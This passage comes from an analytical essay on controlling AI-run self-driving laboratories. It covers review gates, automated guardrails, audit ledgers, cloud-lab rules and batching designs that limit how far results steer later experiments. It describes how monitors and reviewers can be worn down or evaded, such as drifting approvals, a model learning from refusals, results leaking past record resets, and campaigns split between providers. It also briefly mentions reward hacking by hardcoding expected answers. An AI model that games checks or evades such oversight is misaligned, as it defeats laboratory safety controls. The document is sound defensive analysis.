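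Under MONA, an overseer who rewards only what they understand can miss good actions. Such an overseer would not have rewarded Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on systems of early 2025 but don't recommend it for them.

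### What carries over to a frozen model

MONA changes what a model learns during training, so a laboratory can't apply it to a frozen model during a campaign. The laboratory could use a model already trained with MONA, which should be less likely to have learned multi-step strategies from rewards. But the proof concerns incentives in training, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model trained only on single steps can still behave coherently over many. The loop also doesn't need such strategies in the weights, because the record and the selection rule are enough for a search.

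MONA's way of scoring does carry over to experiments. A one-step selection rule is short-sighted in the same sense as MONA's training, and a rule that plans the whole campaign corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning. To complete the parallel, a reviewer would score each experiment before it is run by estimating how useful it will be. In the cell-culture example, a one-step information rule gave the reading before treatment a score of zero. A reviewer would score it highly, because they know the reading after treatment is coming. The reviewer would give a low score to a strange pair of steps that only paid off together, for reasons nobody could explain.

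This loop is still closed. The reviewer and the model both judge the experiment in round 12 without its result, but with the results of the 11 earlier rounds. If the reviewer starts to favour experiments that resemble the one with last week's best yield, approval gradually comes to depend on outcomes again. This is hard to prevent when the purpose of the campaign is a high yield.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could consult a prediction market or commission a research project before approving a step. That is feasible when training happens offline, but in a running campaign the robots and samples would have to wait for the review.

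### Reviewers at laboratory speed

Waiting for human review would add considerable delay. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, which leaves a reviewer six minutes for each. The dye-mixing robot took about five minutes per round, day and night. GPT-5's campaign had few rounds but 29,527 mixtures to review. At one minute each, that would take 492 hours, or about 12 working weeks. At ten minutes each, it would occupy nearly five people for the full six months.

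Reviewing whole plates is quicker, but a reviewer who sees only the plate layout could easily miss one odd well among 384. Grouping experiments to save the reviewer's time also makes each approval a larger step, which works against Farquhar and colleagues' advice to make the step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion even when other evidence counts against it. A review gate could easily encourage it, because nearly all the proposals are safe. In a made-up case, one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of those while refusing 5 per cent of all proposals. About one refusal in 55 then stops a dangerous proposal, and the rest delay safe work. After a few months of complaints, the reviewer might well become more lenient. If the share of dangerous proposals caught fell to 50 per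 cent, five times as many would get through. The gate's statistics might even look better, because there would be fewer refusals.

Mixing in a few proposals that are known to be dangerous, and that the robots would never run, would show whether a reviewer still catches them. This takes little effort and measures whether review works more directly than the refusal rate does.

A reviewer who has followed the whole campaign may also be a worse judge of the next step. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, a copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time agreed better with the human raters than the judge inside the loop did. Those judges were language models, so the result only suggests that the same might be true of people. But a reviewer needs the history to spot a slow drift, even if it may impair their judgement. Two reviewers could divide the work, with one reading only the new proposal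 and the other only the trend.

### Automated gates

Software can check proposals at the speed of the robots, provided the system has a place for the check. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes the software layer that turns a language model's output into instrument commands, which can include safety checks. How easy the output is to check depends on the interface. One agent for an atomic force microscope writes Python code that runs directly, so checking it requires working out what arbitrary code will do. An agent for a thin-film reactor is easier to check because it can only fill in a structured request, which software translates into one of a small set of operations.

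Bengio and colleagues would use the Scientist AI itself as the guardrail. It generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. For example, the rule "release no toxic gas" might forbid any release, or only a release above the legal limit. If an experiment has a 20 per cent chance of releasing some toxic gas and a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, a guardrail with a 1 per cent threshold blocks it, because the strict reading is plausible. If the probability estimate is uncertain, they would lower the threshold.

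A risk threshold for each action has the same problem as a human reviewer, because 100 experiments with a 1 per cent risk each have a combined risk of about 63 per cent if the risks are independent. A risk budget for the whole campaign would be safer. The software would add up the estimated risks and stop when the total reached, say, 1 per cent. If each estimate is right given what has already happened, the true risk of the campaign can't exceed that total, whether or not the risks are independent. But at 0.1 per cent per experiment, the campaign would have to stop after ten experiments.

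The full guardrail is still only a plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models as a short-term version, though they say these models are not perfectly reliable. *Safe-SDL* (2026) reports that current models show significant safety failures on LabSafety Bench, a test of laboratory safety knowledge, and concludes that safety has to come from the architecture around the model.

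That architecture begins with a list of limits on the state of the laboratory, such as maximum temperatures, incompatible chemicals and areas where a robot arm may not go. A control barrier function then keeps the equipment inside the limits while it is running. For a heater with a limit of 100 °C, let h = 100 − T, where T is the temperature, and let u be the heating rate. In the simplest case, the rule is:

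u ≤ γh

Here γ sets how fast the heater may approach the limit. With γ at 0.1 per minute, the heater may warm by up to 5 °C a minute at 50 °C, by 1 °C a minute at 90 °C, and not at all at 100 °C. If the AI requests 5 °C a minute at 90 °C, the controller allows only 1 °C a minute. *Safe-SDL* calls this minimal intervention, meaning that the controller makes the smallest change that keeps the equipment safe and otherwise preserves the scientific intent.

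A controller that intervenes as little as possible is poorly suited to breaking the loop. It would let the search in the first section reach the best temperature, near 85 °C. It would also let the loop make a poison at that temperature, unless someone had written a limit that covers the product.

*Safe-SDL* also runs each operation through a procedure borrowed from databases. The AI submits a request, software reserves the equipment, a simulation runs the operation, and a test compares the simulated result with the limits. The equipment acts only if the result passes, and a final step confirms the outcome. If any step fails, the procedure aborts, rolls back and logs the failure. The roll-back is the weak part of the analogy because a laboratory can't undo some physical steps, such as mixing two liquids. Barrier functions have a long history in control engineering, but the simulation can catch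 only the hazards that someone has built into it.

In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a ledger with separate, timestamped entries for each proposal, gate decision and device action. The ledger would let an investigator distinguish between a bad proposal, a blocked proposal and a broken instrument. Every action must pass the same safety gate, and low confidence or stale measurements can trigger a request for human confirmation. They have an initial version of the control software but have not yet run the safety tests on real hardware.

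The ledger would help most with periodic review, because the ordinary record lists only the experiments that ran. Forty refused proposals that all moved towards the same forbidden ingredient would be the clearest sign of where a campaign was heading, but the ordinary record would omit them. If the laboratory kept refusals in the ledger and out of the model's input, reviewers could see the pattern in the refused proposals without teaching the model how to get past the gate.

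The schema in the Ginkgo campaign is the best tested of these gates because it screened designs for thousands of real reactions. However, it checked only whether the robots could run the designs.

### Rules for cloud laboratories

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that cloud laboratories like Ginkgo's fit poorly with export controls on materials and technology that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. A cloud laboratory's customer may also be a program running a closed loop, in which case the provider is the last party that can refuse an experiment.

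The U.S. Congress is mostly concerned with building more of these laboratories. The *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) was introduced in the House on 4 March and referred to the science committee. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would set up a network and create at least five new laboratories within four years, according to a summary by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act (Cloud LAB Act)* (NSCEB, 2026). The summary mentions cybersecurity plans but no requirement that anybody approve experiments. The Senate text goes a little further and calls for a plan to build cybersecurity, biosecurity and research security into each laboratory from the beginning. A Senate committee reported a separate bill, the *National Programmable Cloud Laboratories Network Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress,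 2026), with amendments on 13 July 2026.

Rules that would stop an order are further along for synthetic DNA. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a January bill that would require companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences and customers for bad actors. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how such screening has moved from voluntary industry practice towards law, with support from both parties and the industry. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have similar efforts under way. Hopkins expects American requirements could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

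DNA screening checks orders one at a time and covers only one ingredient. A campaign to find a toxic small molecule might never order any DNA. Mathew's *OmnyraCloud*, a project with the research group Apart Research, similarly argues that a series of individually harmless steps in a cloud laboratory can have a dangerous aim and contain no synthetic DNA. OmnyraCloud therefore uses a language model to assess the risks of a whole laboratory protocol in five stages. In a closed loop, however, each protocol may be only one round of the campaign. To see where the rounds were heading, a provider would have to keep each customer's past protocols and screen them together, and a customer could still split the campaign between two providers.

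## Limiting adaptation without relying on a reviewer

A review gate stops a bad experiment only if a person or a program recognises it. A laboratory can avoid depending on this by limiting how far results may influence later experiments, however harmless those experiments look. It has at least five ways to do so:

| Restriction | What it removes from the loop | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
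| Fix all experiments in one batch | The return of results to the model | The choice of a winner at the end |
| Allow a few large batches | Most of the returns | Results between batches |
| Cap the number of rounds | Every round after the cap | Results up to the cap, and any record the next campaign inherits |
| Empty the record between campaigns | The memory of earlier campaigns | Everything within a campaign, and whatever people or publications carry over |
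| Restrict proposals to a closed list | Options outside the list | Every result, and all steering within the list |

With a single batch, the selection rule chooses every experiment before there are any results. If the solvent loop had to fix its 20 runs in advance and split them evenly, its average yield would be 45 per cent under either chemistry, compared with 60 and 58.5 for the closed loop. The laboratory would still learn which solvent is better. If it then used that solvent to make its product, the production run would in effect be a second round based on the results of the first.

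A cap on rounds achieves little by itself. A cap of five rounds would stop the crystal search with 32 positions left, from 673 to 704. If the next campaign inherits the record, it finishes the search in five more rounds, but if it starts with an empty record, the same function repeats the same five tests.

### How results get around a reset

People can easily undo the emptying of the record by accident. In the crystal search, the range "673 to 704" can stand in for the whole record of five tests, so anyone who adds it to the next question undoes the deletion. The range could come from a published paper. If a laboratory publishes its results and the model in its next campaign can search the literature, the model can find those results even though the laboratory deleted its own list. GPT-5 received both internet access and a preprint partway through the Ginkgo campaign, and King describes AI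 scientists as connected to the literature by design.

People also carry results from one campaign to the next. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes Minerva, software that chooses plates of up to 96 reactions at a time, which the researchers used at the drug company Roche. They started each campaign without data from earlier ones, but for their second nickel-catalysed reaction they reused the set of ingredients and temperatures that had worked for the first.

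Experimental results can also affect later predictions through retraining. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending feedback from experiments to every stage of a model's development, including the choice of its initial training data. Emptying the record does not remove results already in the weights.

The set of conditions that Sin and colleagues reused is also a closed list. Chemists chose ingredients and temperatures that gave 120,000 combinations, and software removed those in which the solvent would boil. Removed combinations stay out whatever the results. But 88,000 remained, and picking one of them takes about 16 bits of selection, so the loop could still have a large influence on which experiments were run. Closed lists also tend to grow. Ginkgo's staff added more than 20 reagents during their campaign, many of them at GPT-5's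 suggestion, and Sin and colleagues recommend letting chemists change the list between rounds in future.

### The price of fewer rounds

In the crystal search, the number of tests needed under each limit on rounds can be calculated exactly. A batch of m tests at different concentrations divides the remaining positions into m + 1 groups, and the results show which group contains the threshold. If only one batch is allowed, each group must contain a single position, so separating all 1,024 positions takes 1,023 tests.

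Two batches of a and b tests can distinguish (a + 1)(b + 1) positions. This product must be at least 1,024, and the total a + b is smallest when both factors are 32. Each batch then has 31 tests, for a total of 62. The first batch tests positions 32, 64, 96 and so on up to 992, which leaves 32 candidates, and the second tests all but the last of those.

With k equal batches and n positions, the total is k(n^(1/k) − 1), whenever n^(1/k) is a whole number:

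| Batches | Tests in each | Tests in total | Influence of results on later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 5 bits |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 8 bits |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 bits |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of test plans that the results could lead to. With two batches, the results of the first can lead to any of 32 second batches. Going from one batch to two saves 961 tests, which is 95 per cent of what full adaptation would save. It also restores more than half of the influence that the single batch removed.

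Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020) proved in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* that the number of queries needed to search an ordered list of n items in k rounds grows in proportion to k·n^(1/k), even for randomized methods. With only one round, the searcher has to choose queries that cover every possible set of answers.

Adaptation is so valuable here because the positions are ordered. Suppose instead that 1,024 recipes have nothing in common and exactly one works. A failure then rules out only the recipe that failed. For n such recipes tested in up to k batches, Brânzei and colleagues give an average of n(k + 1)/(2k) tests, to within one test. That is 1,024 tests for a single batch, 768 for two, and about 512 for one test at a time. More batches save tests only because testing can stop once the right recipe is found.

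Stopping early can greatly increase a laboratory's gain when tests are expensive. Suppose there are 100 recipes, each of which costs 1 to test and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 101. A laboratory that tests them one at a time and stops at the first success gains 0.63 on average after costs. If it has to fix the batch in advance, its best choice is a single test, which gains 0.01 on average. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (2025) uses examples of this form to prove that the ratio between the two gains can grow without limit.

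A laboratory can use results to decide when to stop early without using them to choose experiments. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) compares fully adaptive choice with a menu of batches fixed in advance, where results affect only when to stop. In one example, the adaptive method is worth 2.28 and the best fixed menu 2.232, about 2 per cent less. In another, the adaptive method is worth 1.19 times as much as the best fixed menu. The loss from fixing the menu never exceeds a constant factor. *Non-Adaptive Evaluation of k-of-n Functions* (2025) gives an exact limit for a different problem, checking whether at least k of n components work. Testing them in a fixed order costs at most twice as much on average as choosing each test from the results so far.

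This compromise deserves more attention as a safety measure. If a campaign has ten batches in a fixed order, its results can influence only how many of them the laboratory runs. That choice carries at most 3.3 bits of information from the results, and it can't lead to an experiment that nobody planned.

### Noise and many dimensions

Suppose each crystal test gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. A single wrong answer sends the ten-test search into the wrong half for good, so the search succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. Running every test nine times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 99 per cent and takes 90 tests. To be about as reliable, the two-batch and one-batch designs must run every test seven times, for totals of 434 and 7,161 tests respectively.

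Simple repetition therefore leaves the gap between the adaptive and fixed designs roughly as wide as before. A better adaptive design would widen it by repeating only the tests whose answers are in doubt. A fixed design can't do this, because nobody knows beforehand which tests those will be. In the single batch, only the test at position 700 distinguishes a threshold at 700 from one at 701, so every position needs its own repeats.

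Group testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture, has the same difficulty. The mixture is positive if anyone in the group is infected. *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (2024) explains that an adaptive design can use most of its tests on infected people, while in a fixed design the number of useful tests per person varies by chance. The survey *Group Testing* (2019) reports a substantial gap between adaptive and fixed designs when about one result in ten is wrong.

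Without noise, the gap between a single batch and an adaptive design can disappear. *Optimal group testing* (2019) considers a large population of n people, of whom about n^θ are infected. If θ is below about 0.41, a single batch needs no more tests than the theoretical minimum for adaptive designs. Above that, a single batch needs more, but two stages are enough to reach the minimum. *Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing* (2026) finds that a second stage also helps in a variant of the problem, reducing one term in the number of tests per infected item from log k to log log k, where k is the number infected.

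When a problem has many settings, a laboratory can't reach certainty by running a larger batch, as it could with 1,023 crystal tests in the threshold search. Six settings with ten levels each give a million recipes, which is more than any laboratory could test, and one result reveals little about most of them. Without adaptation, the laboratory would therefore find a worse recipe with the same number of experiments, or need more experiments to find an equally good one.

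### What benchmarks have measured

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects both kinds of measurement from self-driving laboratories. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the number the laboratory's algorithm needs. Across 33 comparisons it ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and it tended to rise with the number of settings.

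Some of those references were adaptive, such as a human expert or another algorithm. In the 25 comparisons with random, grid or evenly spread sampling, which don't adapt, the median was 7.4. Several of these comparisons came from the same study, and most replayed old data or used simulations, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The loss looks much smaller when compared after equal numbers of experiments. In one study's search for tough mechanical structures with four design settings, a grid needed 18 times as many experiments to match the algorithm, but with equal numbers, the algorithm's best structure was only about 1.2 times as tough as the grid's. In other problems the gap at equal numbers was far larger, up to a factor of 23. It usually peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per setting and then shrank. As Adesiji and colleagues note, the order of the experiments stops mattering once a campaign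 samples enough of the space.

A language model that already knows the subject may also lose little, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it chose genes without seeing any results.

Some studies compare running experiments one at a time with running them in batches. *Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization Via Subspace Acquisition Functions* (2024) tested a new method on 60 mathematical problems, using batches of 1 to 128 and a fixed total number of experiments. Performance fell very slightly as batches grew to 32, and gradually beyond that. The smallest problems allowed 256 experiments after the initial sample, so batches of 32 left eight rounds and batches of 128 left two. In *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025), single experiments made the fastest progress per experiment, but batches of five per setting gave competitive final results in about a twentieth of the computing time.

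Larger batches sometimes help. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) tried batches of 2 to 1,024 on a lung task. Results generally improved up to 128, because larger batches gave more reliable estimates, and then got worse. When *ChemBOMAS* (2025) replayed data on a cross-coupling reaction, batches of 3, 5 and 20 all found the same best result, 96.15, in the third round, but batches of 3 needed only about nine proposals to find it, while batches of 20 needed about 60.

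Theory also suggests that returning results only a few times can be enough. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) studies repeated choices among options whose rewards depend on the circumstances. Returning results in batches unavoidably worsens performance only if the number of batches is below roughly the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of choices. For a million choices, that is about four, ignoring constants. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a harder case, in which the best two options are nearly equal. The closer they are, the more rounds a method needs to use about as few samples as a fully sequential one.

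In simulations by Sin and colleagues, adaptive methods beat an evenly spread design over five rounds, whether each round had 24, 48 or 96 reactions. The evidence from real plates is encouraging but less controlled. For a difficult nickel reaction, two plates designed by chemists had reached yields of only about 5 per cent. An evenly spread first plate reached 51 per cent, and after five rounds the best yield was 76 per cent. The later plates also added experiments, and nobody ran an equally long campaign without feedback, so the gain from 51 to 76 per cent can't all be credited to adaptation.

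### When large batches lose little

Multiwell plates can make a wasteful design practical. The 1,023 tests in the single-batch crystal search would fit on three 384-well plates. If each test took 20 hours and the plates ran at the same time, the search would take 20 hours, compared with 40 for two batches and 200 for ten tests run one after another. The single batch would use about a hundred times as much material as the ten tests, which is a serious drawback for a rare protein but not for a cheap salt.

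A batch also has to contain different experiments. *Batched Bayesian optimization by maximizing the probability of including the optimum* (2024) warns that taking the highest-scoring candidates one by one can fill a batch with near copies. The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to lower the scores of candidates close to those already in the batch.

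Using too few rounds can waste even a large evaluation budget. *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2026) considers a schedule of growing batches that would use up 5,000 evaluations in fewer than 30 rounds. Large batches often made more progress per round, but the main experiments used small, fixed batches so that the budget would last.

The loss in performance is therefore likely to be small when wells are cheap, each batch is varied, and the campaign either covers much of the space or keeps several rounds. But if the loss is small because the campaign keeps several rounds, the campaign has probably also kept most of its ability to steer, since it still reaches nearly the same outcome. Using a few batches mainly lets people examine the results and change the plan between batches.

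### Pauses and the pressure to remove them

The Roche campaigns suggest that laboratories would give up little by working in a few batches with human decisions between them. One took four weeks to improve a process that had taken six months to develop. In the last round of the first nickel campaign, the chemists judged the suggested plate too exploratory and switched to a rule that favoured the best predicted results. They also ran the original suggestion for comparison, and it did worse. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that pausing for a human decision can improve a campaign as well as make it safer.

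The opposing argument is that competition and cost will push laboratories to close the loop. Judging by the medians above, a laboratory that gave up adaptation entirely might need six or seven times as many experiments as its rivals. Leaving the choices to people can also slow the search. In a study that Adesiji and colleagues review, 50 chemists did better than an algorithm for the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the algorithm was ahead on average. King argues that only AI can make science as productive as it needs to be, and he reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for those with a closed feedback loop. The survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues also describes language models for materials research as constrained when they work without such feedback. King and the survey both present arguments about where the field should go, and neither measures what laboratories do under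 commercial pressure.

Cost is a strong reason to keep some adaptation, but a weaker reason to remove the last few pauses. Most of the saving in experiments comes with the first few returns of results, and batches are often faster. *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization* estimates that 192 two-hour reactions would take 16 days one after another, so the researchers ran them in loops of eight, which took four days. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a language model explored data sets by running analyses. Batches of five completed 500 analyses in the time that 100 had taken one by one, with no loss in the number of surprising findings. A fixed plan is also easier to organise. *The Statistics of Noisy One-Stage Group Testing in Outbreaks* (2020) notes that a second stage needs an unpredictable number of tests, which can cause logistical problems.

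Laboratories are under pressure to remove pauses mostly because waiting lengthens the campaign. If a plate takes 20 hours and a decision takes four, pauses lengthen the campaign by about a fifth. With the dye-mixing robot's five-minute rounds, a four-hour decision after every round would make the campaign about 49 times as long. For experiments that finish at different times, the 2026 review of self-driving materials laboratories describes asynchronous optimisation, in which software chooses more experiments without waiting for a whole batch to finish. This keeps the equipment busy but removes the pause between batches. Laboratories with fast or staggered experiments therefore gain the most from closing the loop, while those that incubate plates overnight could keep human decisions with little delay.
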